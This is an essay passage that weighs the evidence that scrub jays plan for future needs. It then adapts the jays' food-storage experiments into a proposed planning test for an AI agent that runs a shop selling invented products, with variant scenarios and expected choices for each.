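Another objection is that a bird's wants don't change much between being full in the evening and hungry in the morning. Further experiments seemed to show jays storing food for a need that differed from their current one. But according to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Suddendorf and Corballis replied that the birds hadn't preferred to store the food that would become more desirable later. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* reports that some of the findings have failed to replicate and that Canada jays did not pass the breakfast test. It is therefore unclear whether jays foresee their needs, but the experiments are a good model for testing a shop agent.

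### A matching test for a shop agent

Suppose an agent runs a machine that sells two invented products, lorps and venks. As in the renamed Blocksworld problems, the invented names make it harder to rely on familiar advice. Customers normally buy only lorps, but during festivals they buy only venks. The agent first runs the machine through several festivals without storage space. It sees venks run out each time, but it can't buy them ahead, so it never earns anything by doing so. The lack of storage corresponds to the jays' powdered food.

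On the test evening, the agent gets storage space for the first time and has $300 to spend. If it spends this on lorps, it can sell them the next day for $360. If it spends this on venks, it can sell them for $600, but only at the next festival, ten days later. Both suppliers close for good after that night. The agent's main goal is a high balance after the festival, and a lesser goal is not to turn away the next day's customers. Buying venks means giving up both the quick profit and the lesser goal.

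A single correct choice wouldn't be enough, because a rule like the one that might explain the jays' behaviour would also choose venks. Two changes to the situation help to separate the possibilities:

| Situation | Restock what sells now | Stock up on what ran out before | Compare the outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festival in ten days, both suppliers close tonight | lorps | venks | venks |
| Festival cancelled | lorps | venks | lorps |
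| Festival in ten days, venk supplier stays open until then | lorps | venks | lorps now, venks later |

When the venk supplier is still open, the agent does best by using lorps to turn its $300 into $360, then spending the $360 on venks that it can sell for $720 in total. Cancelling the festival is a form of outcome devaluation, because venks lose their value before the agent has ever bought them in advance.

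The researchers would also have to check that the agent is really tempted to buy lorps. When it has enough money for both products, it should buy lorps as well as venks. If it buys only venks, serving tomorrow's customers was never much of a goal for it, and it gave up little by choosing venks over lorps.

A jay can face an unexpected evening only once, but researchers can save an AI agent's state just before the choice and run each version hundreds of times from that point. This would show whether the agent chooses reliably or just got lucky.

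Moving the festival from day 10 to day 100 would show whether a long wait deters the agent. It would hardly make the problem harder for a language model, though, because the model only has to read a different date. A longer chain of requirements would be harder. For example, the agent might need a licence to sell venks at the festival, the licence might require an inspection, and the inspector's last open appointment might cost $50 and be available only tonight. The agent would have to work back from the festival to the appointment to see why it should pay.
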